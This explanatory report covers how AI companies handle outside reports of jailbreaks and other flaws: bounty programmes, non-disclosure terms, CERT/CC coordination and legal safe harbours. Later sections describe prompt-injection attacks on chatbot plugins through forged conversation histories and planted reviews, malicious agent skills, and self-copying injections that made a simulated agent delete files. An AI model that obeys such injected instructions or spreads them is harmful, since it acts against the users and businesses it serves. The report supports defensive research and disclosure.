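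Companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' data. Self-interest may be part of the reason, since a developer can lose intellectual property through model extraction, whereas a jailbreak mostly harms other people. Some reports may also be harder to judge than others. Security staff already know what to do when one customer can read another's files. When companies explained why they excluded an AI flaw, eight said that it had no demonstrable impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, and five that they could not reliably reproduce such flaws.

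Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 companies into three profiles. They called 46 companies (17%) proactive because their policies say how to report AI flaws. Another 115 (44%) were silent, with a reporting channel but no mention of AI. The remaining 103 (39%) were restrictive, a label that is a little misleading because only seven of them explicitly refused reports about AI. The other 96 had no channel for reporting any kind of flaw.

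The proactive label can also mislead, because it includes eight companies, OpenAI among them, that mentioned AI issues only to direct them to a separate channel without rewards. Piao and colleagues considered nine companies most supportive because their policies clearly explained what the companies wanted. Google and Meta were among the nine, although both exclude jailbreaks.

A company's written policy does not always reflect what it does. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had a policy that did not mention AI, but it fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code. The study had no data on how companies handled the reports they received, or what they accepted through private programmes.

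Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about such content. The incident database relies heavily on journalists, who are more likely to notice an offensive answer than a quietly repaired data leak, so the true share of such incidents may be lower. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least give people a way to report these problems and keep track of the reports, but do not argue that companies should pay for them.

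### OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic now each have several programmes, and researchers have to work out which one accepts a particular flaw.

OpenAI pays its highest rewards for flaws in its software. In November 2026 it raised the rewards in its Security Bug Bounty, and also applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a decision. An exceptional critical flaw can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

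In March 2026, OpenAI opened a separate public programme for dangerous behaviour that does not qualify as a security vulnerability (*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, 2026). Researchers can report text that hijacks another person's AI agent and makes it leak that person's information or do something harmful. The top reward is $7,500, according to Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT. This was a change for OpenAI, which had previously argued that model flaws did not suit bug bounties because it could not fix them directly.

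A hijacking attack has to work at least half the time to qualify. The rule saves staff from investigating behaviour they may never see again, but it also excludes attacks that could do a lot of damage. An attack that works one time in five will hijack about 200 agents if someone aims it at 1,000.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, though the company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. Anthropic's public bounty also excludes them. Anthropic's bug bounty policy on HackerOne, dated May 2026, covers the company's infrastructure and code, and gives a model safety email address for reporting jailbreaks. The company's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives a different one. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page also has a form, but only for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats.

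*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks* sent its report to the older of the two addresses and got no meaningful feedback. The newer address might not have helped, but a company that wants these reports could easily put the same instructions on all its pages.

### Three programmes for jailbreaks

Researchers who want more than an email address for reports can use three specialised programmes. *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) describes OpenAI's programme, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is similar. Anthropic also has a newer channel for jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking, which it announced when it made Claude Fable 5 available again. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give that channel's terms.

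| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set challenge | Universal jailbreaks that get detailed answers to set questions | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 |
| Open to | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication | Only with OpenAI's consent | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
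| Reporting to other developers | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

The biology programmes are demanding. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get answers to all five test questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI doubled the reward and made the programme permanent, starting with GPT-5.6. It promised to tell participants when the scope changed, so outsiders may not know which newer models the programme covers.

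Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe these as programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but both companies' pages mention only biology. A universal jailbreak would probably also work on the biology questions and therefore qualify. But neither company has a paid programme for reporting a narrower jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon.

Anthropic gives participants accepted into its programme free access to a version of its latest model for testing, which also makes it clear that Anthropic has authorised the work. In return, they let Anthropic use and publish their submissions indefinitely, but they may tell the public only that the programme exists and that they take part in it.

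None of the three programmes offers both payment and freedom to publish. The hacking channel suits academics, who need publications and usually have a salary, but independent researchers may not be able to afford weeks of unpaid work. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, Anthropic has warned that some people may sell jailbreaks on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels. That warning also applies to Anthropic's own unpaid channel.

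Some of the difference in secrecy may reflect a difference in danger. Software companies can repair the flaws that a hacking jailbreak exposes, but nobody can take back instructions for making a pathogen. Barton-Cooper and Gleave instead attribute the difference to government pressure over Fable 5, and both explanations could be true. Either way, the hacking channel shows that Anthropic can accept dangerous findings from strangers without first requiring a non-disclosure agreement.

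Other companies offer less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. Google relies on reporting tools inside its products, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of them. The thumbs-down button let them label an answer unsafe but gave no acknowledgement. The form for reporting illegal content carried a warning that Google might not act on a report. Neither had a place to describe a method that works across many requests, which is what a developer most needs to know about a universal jailbreak.

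### Secrecy and silence

Unlike an embargo, a non-disclosure agreement may never end. Under the biology programmes, a researcher could report a jailbreak, wait for the company to block it and still need permission to discuss it years later. If the company refused, the public would not learn that the safeguard had failed or how long the fix took.

The agreements may also stop researchers from warning other companies. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic says researchers are free to report similar flaws elsewhere and that it "will never attempt to restrict such disclosures". But participants in its biology programme may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without consent. If the same jailbreak works on Claude and on a rival's chatbot, it is unclear which rule applies. A cautious researcher would probably ask Anthropic first, and the delay would leave the rival exposed.

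The companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons is among the most dangerous things a researcher could post online. The test questions would be less useful if everyone could prepare for them, and details of the classifiers could help attackers. Anthropic says only that the agreement is meant to protect the programme's confidentiality, but for ordinary software flaws it asks to coordinate the timing of publication to prevent harm to its services, its customers and other people.

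These reasons justify hiding prompts and dangerous answers, but not hiding the fact that someone got past the safeguards once they have been repaired. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want narrower agreements. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. This would keep most of the protection, and the company could no longer hide an embarrassing result.

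Strict agreements may also discourage skilled people from taking part. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 biology bounty, many commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, objected to its terms. One worked in a relevant area but thought signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask". These comments do not show how many people stayed away, and OpenAI has not said how many applied. The objection is still reasonable, because participants give up the right to publish before they know whether OpenAI will accept their findings.

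People who report outside the bounties risk getting no real answer, as Barton-Cooper found with xAI. Better connections help but don't guarantee action. Gleave's non-profit, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. In its experience, companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for updating safeguards and don't promise to act.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest some silence may be deliberate. If a company records a warning and someone is later harmed, lawyers could use the record to argue negligence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that this could discourage developers from documenting risks. They also note that OpenAI supported a bill in April 2026 to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, though it later backed away from that position.

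This shows that companies worry about liability, but not that this worry caused any particular report to go unanswered. Outsiders can't tell whether a company withheld a reply for legal reasons or just neglected its inbox. Ignoring reports also gives a company little legal protection, because the researcher keeps a copy of the email. Companies could settle the question by publishing how many jailbreak reports they receive, how quickly they answer and how many lead to a change.

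### One report to seven companies

Reporting an attack through a coordinator can make it easier to see when developers don't respond. In early 2025, David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle each reported a jailbreak to the coordinator CERT/CC. The first worked on eight AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's. The second worked on all of these except Meta AI. Both needed almost no rewording from one service to the next, which suggested that the services shared a weakness.

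CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), also known as VU#667211, records when the centre notified each company:

- 6 March 2025: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI.
- 18 March: Meta.
- 8 April: X, listed as the company behind Grok.
- 25 April: The centre published the note.

The first five companies therefore had 50 days' notice, Meta had 38 and X had 17. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot among the affected services but does not list Microsoft among the companies notified.

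According to the note, the centre had received a statement from only one of the seven companies, DeepSeek. The company thanked the reporters on 27 March but disagreed with part of the report. It said the internal settings its model seemed to reveal were hallucinations, so nothing had leaked, and it classed the problem as a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. It also promised to keep improving the model's protection.

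The six may still have acted. According to another part of the same note, "various affected vendors" had provided statements and changed their services to block the jailbreaks. That is hard to reconcile with six missing statements, unless some companies answered privately or the centre did not update the individual entries. A business that used Claude or Gemini could not tell from the note whether its supplier had fixed anything.

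The centre still contacted competing companies about the same flaws and published without needing their approval, which Kuzsmar and Liddle would have found difficult to do alone. It described the jailbreaks in general terms, without printing working prompts, and rated them as low severity when considered on their own. However, it could not make a company reply. Publication usually puts pressure on a software vendor because customers ask when the patch will arrive, but here customers had no version number to check and no patch to install.

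### Legal risk for researchers

Researchers may also stay silent because testing a model can break its developer's rules. To show that a chatbot will help with a crime, a researcher usually has to ask it to do so, which the terms of service forbid. The company can then sue or, more likely, close the researcher's account, which can end the project if it studies only that company's models. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws.

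Criminal prosecution is a more remote danger. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop seeking charges against good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. But that policy does not stop companies from bringing civil cases. It was also written for security research, so it may not cover tests of whether a chatbot gives racist advice or encourages self-harm.

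In 2024, a group of researchers proposed that AI companies promise not to sue over good-faith safety research (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). The group had examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that the implied threat of a ban was enough to discourage safety research. The damage is hard to measure because a company might never need to carry out the threat.

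Existing protections mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* also objected that Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which would let a company embarrassed by a finding judge the researcher responsible for it. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed people to stress-test its API but made no explicit legal promise.

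Supporters of AI research also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption covering research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, and the supporters feared that getting around a model's safeguards might count as doing so. The Office considers requests for exemptions every three years.

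The request for an exemption from section 1201 failed in October 2024. The Copyright Office agreed that the research was important, but found that the obstacles researchers described, such as account bans, came from the companies' control of their platforms, not section 1201, so an exemption would not have removed them. The decision left researchers dependent on what each company was willing to promise, though it did not make jailbreaking illegal.

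Some of those promises have improved. After seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for many companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the new text builds on a 2022 version for ordinary software, which many companies had adopted. With a standard text, researchers don't have to interpret a different promise for each company, but adoption is voluntary.

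Anthropic's position is less clear. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy, but reserves the sole right to decide what qualifies. It puts jailbreaks out of scope, yet invites people to report them by email. A researcher could reasonably take the invitation as permission, but a lawyer might advise against relying on it. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding one sentence saying that the safe harbour covers people who find and report jailbreaks.

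### A clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house as a longer-term solution. It would accept reports all year, check who submitted them, and judge their severity by a common standard instead of leaving this to each developer. It would then alert every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once, under a time-limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay a reward funded by the developers, and release figures on how long each model took to fix.

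The coordination centre that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2025 would do much of the same work. The newer plan adds rewards and public statistics, which would address two of the main complaints about current programmes. Researchers could be paid without giving up the right to publish, and outsiders could see which companies were slow to handle reports.

The plan also has weaknesses. Developers would pay for the rewards, so the clearing house would need rules to stop them from withdrawing money after a bad result. It would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, making it an obvious target for criminals and foreign governments. A company that ignored CERT/CC could also ignore the clearing house, unless a law or contract required it to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to start with narrower agreements, published grading standards and permanent reporting channels,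 none of which needs a new institution.

FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is an early version of one part of such a system. It is a free, open-source website that helps people write a report and work out who should receive it. Its developers first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). They found that researchers often did not know where to send a report, and that organisations receiving one rarely passed it on.

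Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimated that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. FLARE-AI uses one form with six required fields and up to 30 optional ones. It shows only relevant questions, so someone reporting a biased answer does not have to complete the fields for a data leak.

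The website then suggests which developers, coordinators and incident databases should receive the report, and the reporter chooses among them. It also produces a file that other organisations' software can read. At the start, it asks whether the case involves sexual images of children. If so, it directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the material, because possessing it can be a crime regardless of intent.

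Reports can also go to CERT/CC through VINCE. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC staff could then handle an AI flaw much like an ordinary software flaw, assigning it a CVE number and publishing a note. The university sees FLARE-AI as a possible link to an AI cybersecurity clearing house that recent US federal initiatives have called for.

FLARE-AI makes reporting easier, but it does not oblige anyone to respond. Anthropic and Google advised on its design, but that does not commit them to act on the reports it sends them. It launched as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues said it delivered reports directly to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a report that the user could download.

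There is little sign yet that people are using the reporting system. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Carnegie Mellon University said how many reports the system had handled, or named a flaw that a developer had fixed because of a report. When it launched, Zhu and colleagues were still inviting readers to try it with a test report.

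## How attacks reach products built on a model

A model developer can respond to every attack report it receives and still leave many people exposed, because it controls only the model. Other companies decide which products use it, what data it can read and what actions it can take.

Attacks reach products built on a model in two ways. First, a company that adds a commercial model to its website inherits the model's weaknesses, so a jailbreak for the model may also work on the company's sales assistant. Second, a company may connect a model to tools, such as web search or a mailbox, that bring in text written by strangers. If the model follows instructions in that text, it can use the tools to act on mail, files or accounts. People use "plugin" for both a model added to a website and a tool connected to a model, and many products have both.

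### Why access matters

A furniture shop might put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about sofas. A visitor who gets past the chatbot's instructions can make it write a school essay, which slightly increases the shop's bill. The visitor can also embarrass the shop a little by posting a screenshot of the chatbot insulting the furniture.

The shop then connects the chatbot to its order records so it can tell customers when their sofas will arrive. The same trick might now reveal someone else's address, even though the model is no easier to fool than before. If the shop later lets the chatbot send email, an attacker may also be able to write to customers in the shop's name.

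If a store's chatbot reads product reviews, an attacker can target it without talking to it. They can put instructions in a review for the chatbot to read when a customer asks about the product.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) attributes new security problems to tools that can reach data in other apps and act for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which OpenAI published a month later, acknowledges that the company's browser agent becomes "a higher-value target" as it gets more done. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". If so, companies that build on models have to limit the damage partly by restricting what the model can reach.

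Researchers have studied attacks through tools since 2023, when OpenAI let outside companies write plugins for ChatGPT. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with demonstrating indirect injection through the output of a model's tools. OpenAI has since replaced plugins with custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up and share. According to Liu and colleagues, a survey of 755,297 custom GPTs found 2,051 that broke OpenAI's policies. Custom GPTs run on a company's servers, so this early work is of little use for understanding newer add-ons that run on the user's own computer.

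### Counting chatbots on ordinary websites

The best evidence on products that plug in a commercial model comes from *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a University of California, Santa Barbara study of 17 plugins that small organisations use to put a chatbot on a website. The researchers left out expensive business systems such as Zendesk, which they considered less prone to these problems.

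Seven of the plugins were for WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites. The researchers searched its plugin marketplace for ChatGPT chatbots and got 116 results. They kept only plugins that had at least 50 installations, used a language model for a chatbot, ran on the test site and could draw on a website's own content. They found the other ten plugins, which work on any website, through search engines and blog posts.

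With the WordPress plugins, the website's own server sends requests to the model developer, using API access that the site owner pays for. The other ten are hosted, which means requests pass through the plugin maker's servers, and the site owner pays the maker a regular fee.

Each plugin leaves a recognisable marker in a web page's code. The researchers looked for these markers in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found them on 10,417 websites in the August 2024 edition and 17,474 in the April 2025 edition. Most of the sites were small, but some belonged to local governments, universities and international airports.

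A marker does not prove that a chatbot works, so in September 2024 the researchers visited a random sample of 200 of the sites. Of these, 195 were online, 180 still had the marker, 162 showed a chatbot and 125 had one that answered. More than a third of the sites in the headline count therefore lacked a working chatbot. But the count also misses every site that used a plugin outside the 17.

### How plugins undo the model's ranking

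A model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each labeled by source. The "system" label marks the builder's standing instructions, "user" marks what the visitor types, "assistant" marks the model's earlier answers, and "tool" marks material a tool fetched. Developers train models to give the most weight to system messages and to distrust instructions in user and tool messages. They call this ranking the instruction hierarchy.

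The ranking works only if the labels are right. The model cannot check who wrote a message, so it relies on the software that assembled the conversation. Kaya and colleagues found two common ways that plugins mislabel messages.

Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 sites, kept the conversation history in the visitor's browser, which sent it back with each new question. The plugins did not check whether anyone had changed the history, so a malicious visitor could invent earlier parts of the conversation. Seven of the eight accepted false system messages as well as false answers from the assistant, so the visitor's text could reach the model with the same authority as the site owner's instructions.

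The other weakness was in how plugins handled text from the website. Fifteen could automatically copy this text so that the chatbot could answer questions about it, but they did not separate the owner's product descriptions from strangers' reviews and comments. Seven of them gave all of the copied text to the model under the system label, although the model's training would have led it to treat the same text as untrusted under the tool label.

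In both cases, the plugin bypassed the developer's defence. Kaya and colleagues point out that developers train and test the ranking on correctly labelled conversations. A defence may therefore look stronger in the developer's tests than it is on a real website.

Site owners had little chance of noticing an attack. None of the eight plugins showed forged messages in its control panel, and most of the fifteen did not show which passages the chatbot had retrieved. An owner who checked the records after a strange answer might see only an ordinary question.

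### What correct labels are worth

To measure the effect, the researchers built a simulated shop chatbot and tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They ran each combination of model, instructions and message label ten times. Overall, forging the history made attacks three to eight times as likely to succeed. Attempts to get the chatbot to do unauthorised work, such as coding, succeeded 25–100% of the time with broken labels and 0–25% of the time with correct ones.

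The attack also worked less often when the site owner's instructions were stricter. On the five OpenAI models, a false system message got the chatbot to write code in 98% of trials with loose instructions, 62% with stricter ones, and 24% with instructions that specifically ruled out coding. The same request never worked on these models when the researchers sent it as an ordinary visitor's message.

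Careful instructions did not protect the chatbot's tools. In another test, the chatbot could notify staff when a customer mentioned certain topics, and the attacker tried to make it post a suspicious link to the whole company. On the OpenAI models, a false system message succeeded in 30% of trials with loose instructions and 60% with the strictest ones. A chatbot told to stick to selling water bottles still has no guidance on when to distrust a request to send a notification.

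Correct labels did not always protect the tools either. An attacker acting as an ordinary visitor still misused the notification tool in every trial on the three Google models and in about a third of trials on the three Anthropic models, but almost never on the OpenAI models. Repairing a plugin therefore restores whatever protection the underlying model has, which was very little for some of these models.

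The researchers also tried the forged-history weakness on 300 real sites, all using the most popular plugin, to collect chatbots' system prompts and make their simulation realistic. Asking for the prompt worked on 1% of the sites, while a false system message worked on 56%. Using false assistant messages as well, they obtained prompts from 219 sites. About three-quarters of the prompts were close to standard templates, so most contained little that was secret.

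The researchers put contact details in every request, let site owners opt out and made no lasting changes apart from entries in the plugins' logs. Opting out is weaker than consent, though, and many small site owners would never have noticed the requests. The results from live sites made the study more convincing, but getting them meant testing a flaw on people who had not agreed to it.

The tests used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models resist injection much better, as OpenAI's results for Astra show, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. A better model does not correct the mislabelling, though, because the mislabelling is in the plugins.

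### Reviews that the chatbot reads

To find out how often real chatbots read text written by strangers, Kaya and colleagues randomly chose 100 online shops with working chatbots that used the most popular plugin. Forty-one of the shops accepted reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked each of those 36 shops' chatbots about particular complaints, and 13 replied with details that could only have come from customers.

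This is the source of the finding that 13% of shops had exposed their chatbots to third-party text. It does not show that anyone had attacked them. The researchers planted nothing and did not report finding malicious reviews. With a sample of 100, the true figure for shops using this plugin could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. It could also be higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss individual customers.

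In the simulation, the researchers hid an instruction in a product comment to make the shop's chatbot search for a competitor and recommend it. Giving the comment to the model under the tool label was safest, and some other methods plugins used made the attack up to five times as successful. Even with the tool label and careful instructions, the attack worked in about 5–10% of trials, often enough that a busy shop would see it happen regularly.

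By April 2025, two months after the same plugin began to offer tools, 144 of its chatbots had them connected. Forty-three could search the web, 40 could use an appointment calendar and 42 had custom tools written by their sites' own developers. Leaked descriptions suggested that some of the custom tools could look up orders, help recover passwords or write emails. The researchers did not test the custom tools because testing might have triggered real actions, so nobody outside the companies knows how well they resist attack.

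### How the plugin makers responded

Kaya and colleagues reported the forged-history flaw to all eight plugin makers in October 2024. Four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the conversation record to its own servers and written stricter standard instructions for its customers' chatbots.

The maker of the second most popular plugin acknowledged the problem but did not fix it. Some customers' systems depended on being able to change messages, so the maker called the fix "a delicate balance". Its plugin now records a warning when it detects a forgery. The other six makers had either not replied or not acted by the time the paper came out.

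The researchers also told the two leading makers that their chatbots could read malicious text from web pages, and neither did anything about it. The response to smaller problems was a little better. One maker promptly stopped its plugin from displaying the owner's instructions to visitors. Another only partly fixed a plugin that exposed its customers' OpenAI keys, which strangers could have used to run up bills.

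The forged-history flaw was not very subtle, but it went unnoticed for almost two years in the two most popular WordPress plugins. Each plugin already had more than ten CVE entries for ordinary web vulnerabilities, so security researchers had evidently examined both, but only for the kinds of mistake they already knew.

### Connectors and agent skills

Larger products have similar problems with the tools that let a model read from other services or act in them. In September 2026, the security company Zenity Labs disclosed three flaws in Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building business agents. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that an attacker could put instructions in a sales enquiry form, hijack the agent that read it and steal customer records without anyone clicking a link. Salesforce had fixed all three by 19 August, five weeks before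 Zenity published.

Governments have also begun to warn about agents. In May 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on adopting agents carefully. In its announcement, CISA (2026) noted that organisations increasingly use agents in "mission-critical environments".

Installing an agent skill takes even less technical knowledge than installing a connector. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with small programs, that tells an agent how to do a job such as preparing invoices. The agent usually runs those programs with all the permissions of the person who installed the skill. Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025, and within three months community websites listed more than 98,000 of them.

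Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two of these websites in January 2026. An automated search flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran each one in an isolated environment with fake passwords as bait, and examined the 762 that did something worrying. They confirmed that 157 were malicious, or about one in 630 of the skills collected. More than half came from a single attacker who impersonated well-known brands.

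Earlier scans had labelled as many as 26.1% of skills potentially risky, but they could not distinguish malicious skills from carelessly written ones. Liu and colleagues' figure is a better measure of deliberate attacks, though it will have missed any malicious skill that looked harmless in the first search.

Other registries seem to be worse. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's count of more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, about 20% of that registry. ClawHub distributes skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. *SKILLLITE* also cites a June 2026 notice from CERT-EU, the computer emergency team for the European Union's institutions, about a fake "DeepSeek-Claw" skill that tricked both developers and agents into running malicious installation steps.

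*Technical Report* (2026) confirmed only 76 malicious skills in an old copy of ClawHub, but it left some of the skills its scanner flagged unchecked for lack of time. It also reports attackers uploading many skills at once. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which analyses 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, likewise traces most of them to a few large campaigns. One group can therefore quickly change the share of a registry's skills that are malicious, so these counts are not much use for judging whether the problem is growing.

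Malicious skills are clearly a real problem outside the laboratory, but most are familiar supply-chain attacks rather than a new kind of prompt injection. In these attacks, someone hides malicious software in a component that other people install, and *MalSkillBench* puts most of its sample in this category. Skills make such attacks easier to disguise because an agent has ordinary reasons to ask for a password or run a setup command. None of these counts measures how many people installed the skills or lost anything.

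The websites that list skills responded better than the plugin makers, removing all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported. But this does not delete the skills from the computers of people who have already installed them. *MalSkillBench* describes a skill that made every later session of the agent fetch the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

Security scanning by the registries helps less than users might expect. *MalSkills* (2026) found 400 malicious skills across seven registries, including 262 in three registries that claimed to have security checks. The platforms had received reports of all 400 but had not yet confirmed them.

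The skill researchers also had to decide what to publish. *Technical Report* left out some examples that were still active, while Liu and colleagues released their whole dataset after the websites had removed the skills. Both choices were reasonable, because developers of other scanners need real examples to test against, but publicizing a skill that people can still install has little benefit.

Ordinary web pages also already contain strangers' instructions to AI systems. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed 15,300 instances on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers do not display. A few templates accounted for most cases. Some instances may be site owners' attempts to interfere with AI systems that copy their pages, rather than attempts to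 steal something. The count does not show how often models obeyed the instructions.

### Prompts that copy themselves

An injected instruction becomes more dangerous if it can spread. Suppose an email assistant reads a message containing an instruction to copy that message into its replies. If the next recipient's assistant does the same, the instruction passes from one mailbox to another without anyone choosing to send it. Security researchers call a program that spreads this way a worm.

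*Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) presented the first worm for AI applications, named Morris II after the 1988 worm that led to the creation of CERT/CC. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes such earlier work as simulated or narrow. It went further by attacking unmodified OpenClaw software, and its worm spread through several agents in succession. But the agents were on a test network the researchers built to resemble the real one, so the experiment shows that the software was vulnerable, not that such a worm is spreading.

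OpenAI found the same kind of behaviour in its own models. Its automated attacker, GPT-Red, discovered injections that made an agent carry out a harmful task and copy the injection into an email or a file. Cross describes a simulated case in which the agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the injection. OpenAI's examples showed one agent copying the text, not a chain of agents infecting each other. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reported that OpenAI had seen no sign of these injections outside its training environments.

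The demonstrations of self-spreading prompts so far come from laboratories and simulations. This is only partly reassuring, because many products would not record an attack. If other companies' agents keep records as poor as those of the chatbot plugins, a small outbreak could go unnoticed.

OpenAI made the discovery on 27 June 2026 and published it 90 days later, on 25 September. It said it was publishing because the type of attack was new, and it had begun to include self-copying in the training of future models. Companies that use older models still have to protect themselves. The warning gives them a reason to require human approval now before an agent sends bulk messages or overwrites shared files.

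### Who can fix what

When a product built on someone else's model has a flaw, the people who could fix it work at different organizations. The forged-history flaw involved eight plugin makers, about 8,000 websites, and the developers of the models the chatbots used. Each could make a different fix, and the fixes would reach a website at different speeds.

| Who | What they can do | When it protects a website |
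|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train models to resist injected instructions | When the site starts using the newer model |
| Maker of a hosted plugin | Protect the conversation record and label outside text correctly | As soon as the maker changes its servers |
| Maker of a self-run plugin | Make the same changes in an update | When the site installs the update |
| Site owner | Disconnect tools, exclude reviews or turn the chatbot off | The same day, if the owner knows about the problem |

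The model developer can partly protect every product built on its model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes using automated attacks to find weaknesses and train against them before release, and reports that the company's earlier models were highly vulnerable to those attacks. A site benefits from this training only when it moves to a newer model. The developer also can't easily detect a forged conversation, because the request comes from a paying customer's software in the usual form. But it can store conversations on its own servers, as OpenAI already offered to do, and encourage plugin makers to use that service.

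Only the plugin makers could properly repair the forged-history flaw, and they could do it with standard web security techniques. A plugin can keep the history where visitors can't change it, or add a digital signature to each genuine message and reject any message without one. The leading maker took about two months to implement the first technique.

That repair covered about half of the affected sites, because the leading plugin was on roughly 4,000 of the 8,000. Since the plugin is hosted, site owners did not have to do anything, and most probably never knew. Kaya and colleagues' counts for the other seven plugins add up to about 3,800 sites in August 2024 and 5,700 in April 2025. New customers continued to install these plugins after the makers learned of the flaw.

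Separating reviews from the site's own text is harder. Kaya and colleagues built a tool that does this using signs such as usernames and dates. On 30 pages from ten shops, it found all the right sections, made one mistake, and cost about five cents a page. They also used a language model to write stricter instructions for the chatbots' tools, which reduced successful attacks by 40–75%. The paper's peer reviewers warned that neither defence had been tested against an attacker who adapted to it.

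### Whom to tell, and what

Kaya and colleagues' disclosure statement describes reports to plugin makers but mentions none to the model developers or site owners. Starting with the plugin makers was sensible, since they could fix the flaw and the others mostly could not. Sending the details to 8,000 site owners would also have amounted to making them public.

After the plugin makers had failed to act, only the site owners could protect their sites. They needed to know that their plugin had an unrepaired flaw and that they should disconnect any tool that could reach customers' data or send messages, but they did not need to know how the attack worked.

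The researchers could not realistically have held 8,000 conversations, but they could have started with the chatbots capable of the most harm. The leading plugin's flaws in handling tools and outside text were still unfixed, and a small team could have emailed the owners of its 144 tool-equipped chatbots in a day or two.

Other organisations could do some of this work. A coordinator such as CERT/CC, which handled VU#667211, could contact the eight makers together and publish their responses, and FLARE-AI could help direct the reports. WordPress could withdraw an unrepaired plugin from its marketplace. That would not help sites already using the plugin, but it would stop their number from growing, which was the main problem between August 2024 and April 2025.

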